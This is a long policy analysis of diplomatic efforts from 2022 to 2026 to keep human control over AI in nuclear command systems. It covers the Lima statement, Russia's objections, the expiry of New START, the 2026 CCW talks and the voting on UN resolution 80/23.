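Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. American officials said in a White House briefing (2024) that the two governments had been working towards the meeting since Sullivan visited Beijing in late August. China was therefore already preparing for a summit that would produce its own sentence on nuclear weapons when it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, preferred to deal with Washington directly, or accepted the Lima wording because it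 was narrower. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the public record gives no reason to prefer any of them.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders "affirmed the need" for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) compares this with the main Chinese account, which has the nuclear sentence in nearly the same words but omits the one about military AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the next day, includes both. The closely matching wording is a good sign that officials had negotiated the nuclear sentence in advance and that neither government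 was misrepresenting the other's position.

The Lima statement covers making a decision but not informing or executing one. Suppose a program merged satellite and radar data, concluded that an attack was under way and warned the president without any officer reviewing the warning. If the president then decided what to do, the arrangement would satisfy the Lima statement. But it would break the American promise of 2022 if the warning counted as an action critical to informing the decision. The same would be true of missiles that fired automatically once a computer had authenticated the president's order.

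China had some reason to prefer the narrow wording, because it was building its first extensive warning system and had not said how much of it would be run by software. But China may not have demanded that wording. Sullivan's 2023 proposal concerned only authorisation, and Dean's appeal also centred on who decides. By 2024 Washington had already moved away from the broader formula in its public requests to China.

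Sullivan made modest claims for the result. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it the first such statement by the two countries and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He distinguished arms control, which limits how many weapons states have and where they put them, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima sentence was a form of risk reduction. When reporters asked whether China had changed its position, he answered that the two countries had no agreement at Woodside and now had one.

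The two governments signed nothing and issued no joint document. Sullivan did not explain why, but the circumstances suggest two reasons. A formal text would have required the governments to agree on definitions, and probably to describe how each would carry it out, and a year earlier they had not managed to set up talks on the subject. Biden also had only two months left in office. Asked whether Donald Trump's administration would honour the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

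### What the pledges lacked

The texts use "in the loop", "control and involvement" and "control" without defining them. A president might, for example, approve a rule in peacetime that lets a computer launch missiles if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. A human would have made a decision, but months or years before the launch and without knowing the circumstances. The American promise of 2022 would exclude this, because no human would take part in executing the launch. Under the Lima statement, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the president had kept control of "the decision".

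The later texts also use weaker language. In 2022 the three Western powers wrote that they "will maintain" human control. Under the February 2023 declaration, states "should" maintain it, and at Lima the leaders affirmed "the need" to do so. Only the 2022 wording is phrased as a promise about a government's own conduct. None of these declarations has legal force.

The American declaration, which had lost its nuclear clause, had the best-organised follow-up talks. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met to discuss it and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The Lima statement came with no meetings, deadline or committee, and Sullivan was careful not to predict further steps. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration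 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still suggested that Washington could build on the statement by opening an official dialogue with China on military AI.

After China's agreement at Lima, Russia was the only P5 state that had not joined any of these pledges. Dean had appealed to both Russia and China in May 2024, and Depp had recommended the regular P5 meetings as the best place to seek a common commitment. Depp expected resistance from Russia in particular, because it champions nuclear systems that make it unclear how far humans are in control.

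## Russia's refusals and great-power distrust, 2022 to 2026

Russia came closest to rejecting a pledge of human control on 30 October 2025. Mexico's draft of what became resolution 80/23 supported the commitments that the other four P5 states had already made. The Russian delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such initiatives were "clearly premature" and that, without agreed definitions, "any declarations or commitments" on AI in nuclear command would inevitably be speculative, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia voted against the draft and urged other governments to do the same.

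Russia's delegate dismissed this kind of declaration in general but did not mention the three-power pledge of 2022 or the American appeal of May 2024, so Russia did not refuse that particular pledge. The table lists Russia's refusals separately from what it has left open.

| Proposal | Russia's position |
|---|---|
| A pledge of human control over nuclear use | Has not joined one, and calls declarations on the subject speculative |
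| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | Voted against it |
| New legal limits on military AI | Sees no convincing reason for them and considers it too early to discuss them |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Rejects them as "destructive" |
| Nuclear arms talks kept separate from the war in Ukraine | Rejected them in January 2024 |
| UN discussion of military AI in general | Accepts it if governments decide by consensus |

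Russia (2026) explained its position most fully in a working paper that June for UN consultations on military AI. It did not object to multilateral talks or to a study of the risks, but it thought governments should agree on basic terms before they even began to discuss restrictions. It also called restrictions that impede "legitimate innovation" unacceptable. Agreement on terms could make Russia willing to discuss restrictions, but it would still reject any that impede such innovation.

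These refusals may not extend to private talks. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that Russia was discussing with China and the United States a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. If the report was right, Russia was willing to consider limits with those two governments that it had opposed at the UN. But according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), Bessent mentioned Trump and Xi, but not Vladimir Putin, when he described the understanding on military AI reached at Shenzhen.

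### What Russia means by human control

Russia does not reject human control as such. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI and said that the official who orders their use is responsible for the result. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) that Russia consistently emphasises the human role in military AI. He was speaking as a scholar, and both his remarks and the submission concerned military AI in general. The clearest official text on nuclear weapons is Russia's published deterrence doctrine, revised in November 2024, under which the president decides on their use. The doctrine does not deal with AI and contains no commitment to other governments, but it assigns the decision to a human about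 as clearly as the Lima statement does.

Russia's idea of control is much looser than the Western one. It wants each state to choose its own methods, which need not involve direct control. The methods it lists include testing in realistic conditions, trained operators, limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates, and even supervision of its manufacture and disposal. Russia also counts greater reliability as control, so a machine that breaks down less often would be under more human control even if nobody was watching it. The 2025 submission adds that either a human operator or "the upper-level control system", which could be another computer, should be able to intervene. If Russia applied the same standard to NC3, it could describe a launch system as under human control even if only another program could stop it.

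To reduce risk, the submission also recommends prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. This is sensible on a battlefield, where the alternative might be a weapon that picks its own targets. In a nuclear crisis, though, such AI would shape what commanders believe, which is the use that worries Shanahan most.

### Russia's stated reasons

Russia's most frequent objection, which it also raised in the CCW talks, is that governments have not agreed on what "AI" or "human control" means. This is a serious obstacle to limits on AI used for warning or advice. It matters much less for a promise that only a human may authorise nuclear use, like the one NSCAI proposed, because that promise needs no definition of AI.

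At the UN in 2025, Russia also argued that governments should not separate AI in NC3 from "strategic stability", which roughly means a balance in which no side could expect to gain by striking first. The argument has some merit, because if AI helped American satellites find Russia's mobile missile launchers, it could threaten Russia's ability to retaliate without being part of anyone's NC3. A rule confined to NC3 would not cover that use. But under Russia's approach, a fairly easy promise about launch authority would have to wait until governments had dealt with missile defence, space weapons and much else.

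Russia also distrusts the word "responsible". In its 2026 paper, it asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria. It accuses a group of leading countries of wanting rules that would restrict "undesirable" countries but not themselves, and it opposes "discriminatory export control mechanisms". The objection to export controls has a real basis, since the United States restricts chip exports. The complaint about exclusion also has some basis, since the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023.

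Some of Russia's other arguments are harder to accept. It considers existing law sufficient, but the laws of war mainly cover whom and what armed forces may attack and how, and contain no rule on whether software may filter a missile warning. Russia also refuses to discuss "reliability, explainability and traceability" because it finds them subjective, although it counts reliability among its own methods of control. It seems to object mainly to other governments using these concepts to judge Russian systems.

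The UN bodies where Russia accepts work on military AI are unlikely to produce a binding limit on AI in NC3. Russia considers the CCW expert group the best place for this work and wants it to continue after 2026, but the CCW covers conventional weapons and decides by consensus. Russia also accepts the UN Disarmament Commission, which can only make recommendations. It opposes taking the subject to a new working group or to the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the nuclear test ban. The Conference could in principle produce a treaty on nuclear command, though it has been deadlocked for decades.

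Russia prefers to discuss nuclear questions mainly with other states that have the weapons, which is reasonable because those states know their own systems and would have to carry out any limit. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of Russia, China and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control with the United States, with or without China. He did think the leaders' meeting might bring detailed work on the subject closer.

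Russia is more willing to write international texts on civilian AI. Its draft resolution on AI governance passed a General Assembly committee in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

### Motives that outsiders infer

In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press inferred that Russia, like the United States, wants "a freer hand" to develop weapons that use AI. This motive fits Russia's conduct in the CCW well, but it explains less about Russia's response to the nuclear pledge, because the pledge would leave Russia free to build almost anything as long as a human made the decision to launch.

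A more specific possible reason for Russia's refusal is its existing nuclear systems, which Depp had in mind. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and a pledge would invite questions about how it works. Russia's 2025 submission opposes putting "existing highly automated military systems" into a special category for restrictions, though it does not mention Perimeter. If Podvig is right that Perimeter needs a human, Russia could make the pledge without changing the system, but it might still prefer to avoid the questions.

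Negotiators would also have to decide whether a human order at launch was enough for Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Ballistic missiles also steer themselves after launch, but they arrive within about half an hour, while Poseidon could travel for many hours at depths that radio signals barely reach. Russia would be the state most affected by the decision. The United States complained that Russia had tested Poseidon while the General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting in 2025, according to the transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

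Russia may also be withholding a statement on human control so that it can trade it for concessions later. It has openly linked nuclear talks to the war in Ukraine, but Washington would be unlikely to change its Ukraine policy in return for such a statement. Russia may also want to leave enemies unsure how it would retaliate, because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's and it therefore depends more on nuclear threats. Neither motive appears in Russia's submissions, and the evidence for both is circumstantial.

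### The end of New START

A binding limit on AI in NC3 would need officials who meet regularly, a procedure for complaints and a way to exchange information. New START had all of these, although it did not restrict command systems. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year to settle disputes in private, and the two sides exchanged thousands of notifications about the movement and status of their missiles and bombers.

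The treaty's verification system broke down in stages. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions gave American inspectors an advantage. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission the day before it was due to start. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He cited American support for Ukraine, including what he described as help with attacks on Russian bomber bases, and he wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and most of its notifications.

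In the June 2023 speech where he proposed an accord on AI, Sullivan also offered Russia talks, without preconditions, on nuclear risks and on what should follow the treaty. The offer depended on keeping arms control separate from other disputes, as Washington and Moscow had often done during the Cold War. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, rejected it in January 2024, arguing that Russia could not discuss strategic stability with a government that was arming Ukraine and seeking Russia's defeat. Williams's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (NTI, November 2026) still described this as Russia's position.

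Russia's refusal to discuss limits on weapons is easier to understand than its refusal to discuss measures against accidents. A false alarm would be as dangerous to Russia as to the United States, whatever happened in Ukraine. But Moscow may have seen nuclear danger as useful because it made Western governments more cautious about helping Ukraine, and talks that reduced the danger would also have reduced that caution.

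In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Kimball's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (Arms Control Association, 2026) faults Trump for not responding. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Trump's advisers called instead for talks that would include China. Putin's offer would have preserved the numerical limits but not the inspections, so it would have kept little of the verification system that an AI limit could have used, though it might have kept officials talking.

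Russia has also resisted work on verification outside arms negotiations. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. Russia refused to take part and warned that it would give no weight to methods devised without its experts. It argued that nobody could design inspections without knowing what the future treaty would limit. The United States also voted against the group, mainly because of its cost.

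The P5 still meet. Their officials held talks in New York in October 2026, the latest in a series that began in 2010, but no government has described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The meetings are infrequent and have never included heads of state, but they are the closest existing substitute for the forum Russia says it wants.

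### Geneva in November 2026

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 tested Russia's approach in the forum it prefers. The expert group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The group made concessions to reach agreement. Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Russia and the United States had secured the removal of several provisions on human control over AI decisions.

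Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the conference open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

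*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got shorter in closed-door talks. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, and some of his account relies on what delegates told him, but Reuters also reports that delegates argued for hours overnight over a few words.

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
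| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting "negotiations" of any kind. By 2 a.m., supporters of a treaty had already given up the guarantee of a binding result, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text gives states until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and leaves open whether it will be binding.

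The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than campaigners feared. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva mandate does not set such a goal or allow a vote, so Russia or the United States can take part until 2028 and still block a binding text at the end.

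Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed negatively. Even a strong protocol would probably not have covered NC3, but the conference suggests how a similar negotiation on nuclear command would go under the same rules. Russia got most of what it wanted, with American support on many points, although most participants disagreed.

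### China's refusal and American accusations

China is also an obstacle to wider talks. It has rejected three-way arms control since Trump first proposed it in 2019, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Independent estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300. At the UN that October, China repeated that the states with the largest arsenals should first make substantial cuts so that others could join. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

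The difference in warhead numbers makes a fair treaty hard to design. A freeze would lock in China's inferiority, while a common ceiling at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would let China build many more and still comply. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because a state with fewer weapons loses more of its ability to retaliate if rivals learn where they are. These are good reasons to avoid limits on warheads, but weaker reasons to avoid a promise about who orders a launch, and China made such a promise at Lima. They would matter again if anyone wanted to inspect Chinese command posts.

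China also links arms control to other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan, much as Russia had refused talks because of the war in Ukraine. American officials see Chinese secrecy as the main problem. In November 2025 the US delegation told the UN that neither China nor Russia had engaged in "meaningful arms control", and that China was building up its forces "rapidly and opaquely".

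Accusations of secret nuclear tests have deepened the distrust. The United States alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020, which would be roughly 1/1,500 the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It also stands by a contested 2019 assessment that Russia has tested in secret. In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the test-ban treaty's monitoring could not verify its ban on explosions of any size. The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons anywhere in the world, although it often registers much smaller ones.

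Governments are therefore arguing about whether an explosion took place, even though a worldwide network monitors the ground for the shaking that explosions cause. A forbidden program in a command centre would leave no such trace. On-site visits might ease the dispute over tests, but when CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, senior Chinese officials denied making the offer.

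American missile defence gives Russia and China their own grounds for distrust. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned defence of the whole country that would include interceptors in space. Russia and China condemned it as destabilising in a joint statement that May. Interceptors that could stop only a small part of a full Russian attack might stop much of what Russia had left after an American first strike. China has more reason to worry because it has fewer missiles. American officials describe the system as defensive, but a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has to plan for how the system might be used.

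This fear also affects NC3. A state that doubts its surviving missiles would get through has more reason to fire before an attack lands, and so to want faster warning. It may also want backup systems that can send a launch order after its leaders are dead. American missile defence could therefore make Russia and China less willing to accept limits on the systems that most worry the United States.

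### Why a limit that everyone prefers can still fail

Distrust can block an agreement that would leave every government better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Each side would accept the agreement if it trusted the other to comply, but neither can make a credible promise. The table gives invented scores for two possible limits, with higher scores better for the government in question. The scores are based on the assumptions that warning software brings a real advantage and that a machine able to launch weapons by itself brings none, except reassurance against a rival that has one.

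| Who keeps the limit | Limit on warning software | Ban on automatic launch |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 3 | 3 |
| Only the other government | 4 | 2 |
| Neither government | 1 | 1 |
| Only this government | 0 | 0 |

The limit on warning software is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating raises a government's score from 3 to 4 if the other side complies, and from 0 to 1 if the other side cheats. Both governments therefore cheat and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both complied.

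As in Coe and Vaynman's model, a good enough chance of discovery would solve this. Suppose that a breach comes to light with probability *q* before it brings any benefit, and that the agreement then collapses, leaving each side with 1. Cheating on a partner that complies is worth

$$4(1-q)+q = 4-3q$$

which is no more than 3 once *q* reaches one third. An inspector counting warheads could hope to do at least that well over several visits. For software in a secret network, *q* may be close to zero. Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation, because each side can punish the other for a past violation, but a government cannot punish a violation it never discovers.

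The ban on automatic launch is the assurance game that NSCAI had in mind, so the result depends on how confident each government is that the other will comply. If a government thinks the probability that the other will comply is *p*, keeping the ban is worth 3*p* and breaking it is worth 1 + *p*. Keeping it is better only if *p* is above one half.

Suppose Washington puts the chance of Russian compliance at 60%, which is high enough for it to comply too, but learns that Moscow puts the chance of American compliance at only 40%. Moscow would do better to build an automatic launch system. Washington can work this out, so it has to lower its own estimate and may build one too. Neither government wanted such a system, and better information about each other's fears made the outcome worse.

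Real governments may value the outcomes differently from these scores. Many officers would consider a machine that launches by itself too dangerous to accept even if a rival had one, in which case distrust could not undo the ban. The example applies where leaders fear a strike on themselves more than a malfunction, as some Soviet officials evidently did in the 1980s.

Adding a third state makes it harder for each government to be confident that the others will comply. If restraint is worthwhile only when both of the others comply, and a government thinks each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, the chance that both will is 49%. A promise that would hold between any two of them could therefore fail among all three. This gives Washington and Beijing a reason to begin with each other, as they did at Lima, although neither could then be sure what Russia would do.

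## The UN vote and the summits of 2025 and 2026

While the United States and China dealt mainly with each other, Mexico took the question of human control to the UN General Assembly. In July 2025 it began consultations on a resolution about AI in NC3, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of such use. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had promised in 2022 to maintain human control.

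### What the resolution asks for

Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more states added their names, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). None of the 16 has nuclear weapons, and the original six all belong to the 2017 treaty that prohibits them. Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the text would cost nothing and would not create a new process. Egypt supported it but regretted that the consultations had made it much less ambitious, while Switzerland thought the changes had improved it.

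| Paragraph | What the Assembly does | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands human control and oversight of NC3, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated | Nobody by name, but in practice every nuclear-armed state |
| 2 | Urges states to adopt and publish policies that keep AI-assisted NC3 under human control, and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry them out | "Nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so |
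| 3 | Stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | Disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members |
| 4 | Puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the 2026 session | The Assembly |

Paragraph 1 applies to systems, whereas the Lima statement applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The program described earlier merges satellite and radar data and warns the president without any officer reviewing the warning. It would satisfy the Lima statement because the president still decides, but it would probably violate paragraph 1 because nobody oversees the warning. However, the Assembly did not define "oversight", and under Russia's loose idea of control, thorough testing beforehand might be enough.

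The paragraph refers to NC3 systems "that integrate" AI and demands only that humans stay in control of them, so it does not ban AI from NC3. It also applies to machines that follow fixed rules, so it would cover the automatic mode that Soviet leaders rejected for Perimeter.

Paragraph 2 is more specific. In it, the UN General Assembly asks governments to affirm that AI-assisted systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The natural reading is that a machine must not order a launch, but the literal wording also covers a warning system that detects missiles and sets off an emergency conference, and such systems have long been partly automated. The Assembly also asks governments to explain how they put human control into practice, which the earlier pledges left out.

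In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises. Paragraph 2, unlike paragraph 1, may therefore leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, although India described itself as a nuclear-weapon state in the same debate.

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and of the 2022 promise to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. It attributed that promise to France and Britain but not to the United States, which had made it in the same working paper. The resolution does not explain the omission. The United States had not abandoned the promise, since General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in much the same words in 2025.

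### How governments voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The ninth vote against came from the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina and Burundi were the other two opponents without nuclear weapons.

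The committee could have adopted the draft without a vote, as it did with 14 of its 63 texts that session. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* names the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that asked for votes on it. The committee also voted separately on paragraph 4, which put the subject on the next year's agenda, and on a paragraph in the preamble warning that AI's technical limits, including "hallucinations" and biases, could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

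| State | Warning about AI's technical limits | Return to the subject in 2026 | Whole text, in committee and Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
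| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |

The other 29 members of NATO all abstained in committee, making up about two-thirds of the abstentions. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole text but voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted for the resolution. It told the committee that the text sent an important signal about human control, and it encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states.

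The Netherlands and South Korea also abstained, although they had hosted the first two summits on responsible military AI. South Korea even voted against the warning about AI's technical limits. It is unlikely to have objected to the principle of human control over nuclear use, because a year earlier it had presided over the Seoul blueprint, which describes that control as essential.

### What the abstainers said

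India gave the fullest explanation among the nuclear-armed states that abstained. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that humans would make any decision to use India's nuclear weapons, but that AI in NC3 was a very complex subject and governments did not share an understanding of the main concepts. The delegate also said that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

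India therefore stated a policy of human control but declined to vote for one. Depp had found no such statement from India as of March 2024. Like the Lima statement, India's covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. India made it in a speech explaining its votes, whereas paragraph 2 asks for a published doctrine. It is still useful evidence that a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT accepts the minimum that the United States and China accepted at Lima.

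Japan also wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Among supporters, Australia thought the text should have said more about the opportunities, and Switzerland wanted it to acknowledge that AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland abstained on the warning about technical limits because the warning seemed to confuse the general dangers of digital systems with those specific to AI. The criticism is fair, since intruders can also break into rule-based computers, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers without AI.

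But the resolution was more balanced than some of these complaints suggest. Its preamble mentions AI's potential to help with verification and transparency in nuclear disarmament, and none of its four operative paragraphs calls for governments to remove AI from any system. A government that expected AI to improve missile warning could have supported the resolution and still used AI for that purpose under human supervision.

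Reaching Critical Will lists China and Pakistan among the states that explained their votes. Pakistan supported the passage on technical dangers and abstained on the rest, which suggests that it did not dispute those dangers. It more likely hesitated over the demand itself or the prospect of further UN work. Pakistan often objects when UN bodies discuss nuclear weapons without, in its view, paying enough attention to the security of states that rely on them.

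At Lima, China had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but paragraph 1 covers the whole of NC3, including the warning system that China is still building. Paragraph 2 also calls for published policies. In the same committee, China opposed a Japanese text partly because of its demands for nuclear transparency, arguing that each country should adopt transparency measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. These positions make an abstention unsurprising. By abstaining, China could avoid endorsing the wider demand without appearing to go back on what Xi had told Biden.

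Israel and North Korea do not appear on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes. North Korea spoke in the debate, but about other resolutions, which it said violated its sovereignty. It abstained on the two paragraphs that were put to separate votes, which makes its vote against the whole resolution hard to interpret.

### Why the Western powers opposed their own principle

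France delivered a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) begins with their shared goal of a world without nuclear weapons and their commitment to the NPT, and describes their approach to disarmament as incremental. The resolution cites commitments to human control by all three, so they can't have opposed that principle. They more likely objected to what the text attached to it and who would supervise it.

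Mexico tied human control to disarmament. Three of the resolution's four operative paragraphs apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble opens by calling elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. The Western powers reject the prohibition treaty that the original sponsors had joined, though not elimination as a distant goal, and may have seen the resolution as part of the same campaign as the treaty. Zimbabwe voted for the resolution but had the opposite worry, and stressed that its vote was not a licence to use nuclear weapons under human control. Depp attributes the loss of the American declaration's nuclear clause in 2023 to a similar worry.

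The demand is also broader than the 2022 promise, which covers only actions "critical" to informing or executing a decision. Each government can judge which actions are critical. Paragraph 1 of the resolution covers command, control and communications systems without that qualification. For example, the Pentagon might not consider rerouting messages around a damaged link critical, but a network that did this would still fall under the resolution. An engineer monitoring the network might count as oversight, but the three governments would still be accepting a wider rule that they could not interpret for themselves.

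The vote on paragraph 4 is more revealing, because that paragraph contains no claim about AI and no new duty, and only puts the subject back on the agenda a year later. All three governments opposed it, which suggests that they did not want the Assembly to examine their command systems regularly. The evidence is not conclusive, since states that dislike a resolution routinely vote against its follow-up, although Belgium, Canada and Japan treated the two as separate questions.

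In its statement on the nuclear resolutions, the United States also denied that disarmament suffered from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and blamed Russia and China. It asked sponsors to submit their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years. On a separate resolution about military AI in general, Washington warned against "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology. The Arms Control Association connects this attitude with Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

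That cannot fully explain the positions of Britain and France, which neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States against. Britain and France could accept UN discussion of military AI as long as it was not specifically about nuclear command.

A vote against a resolution can also serve a legal purpose. Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but lawyers treat them as possible evidence of customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. Such rules can bind a state that has signed no treaty. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can usually exempt itself, and a clear vote against helps to document the objection. Nuclear-armed states evidently pay attention to whether such rules are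 forming. According to the UN transcript of the debate, Pakistan and Israel denied that the prohibition treaty had contributed to customary law.

One divided vote falls far short of establishing a customary rule, especially when every state with nuclear weapons withholds its support. A government might sincerely intend to keep humans in control and still vote against a "demand" for it, to keep its commitment voluntary. This motive is an inference, but it fits the combination of pledges and votes better than the suspicion that the three governments wanted machines to launch their weapons.

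The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Mennesson and Harjani are more hopeful and regard it as a key platform for further dialogue on the human role in nuclear command systems. The resolution gives governments without nuclear weapons a text to cite, and it prompted India to state its policy. But those governments can continue a dialogue for years without the participation of the states whose systems they want to discuss.

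By voting no, the Western powers also gave rivals a reason to doubt their promises of human control, which cannot be verified and are useful only if rivals believe them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, as having affirmed human control in some form. Yet when the Assembly voted on a text demanding it, four voted against and China abstained.

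### From A Coruña to the P5 talks

The third summit on responsible military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the week New START expired. Spain, like the two earlier hosts, had abstained on Mexico's resolution. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's declaration, compared with 61 of 96 at Seoul. Britain and France endorsed it, but China again declined, as did the United States, which had supported the Seoul blueprint. Any nuclear clause adopted at A Coruña would therefore have had less backing than Seoul's.

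The American withdrawal mattered more than the lower total. By early 2026 the United States had voted against the Assembly's demand for human control of NC3 and withdrawn from the main political process on military AI outside the UN. It still promised in its domestic policy to keep a human in the loop, but it was no longer asking other governments to join it in making that promise.

The NPT review conference in the spring was another opportunity. Paragraph 3 of resolution 80/23 had mentioned "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", and the three Western powers had presented their promise at the previous conference in 2022. The spring conference ended on 22 May without consensus, as the previous two had.

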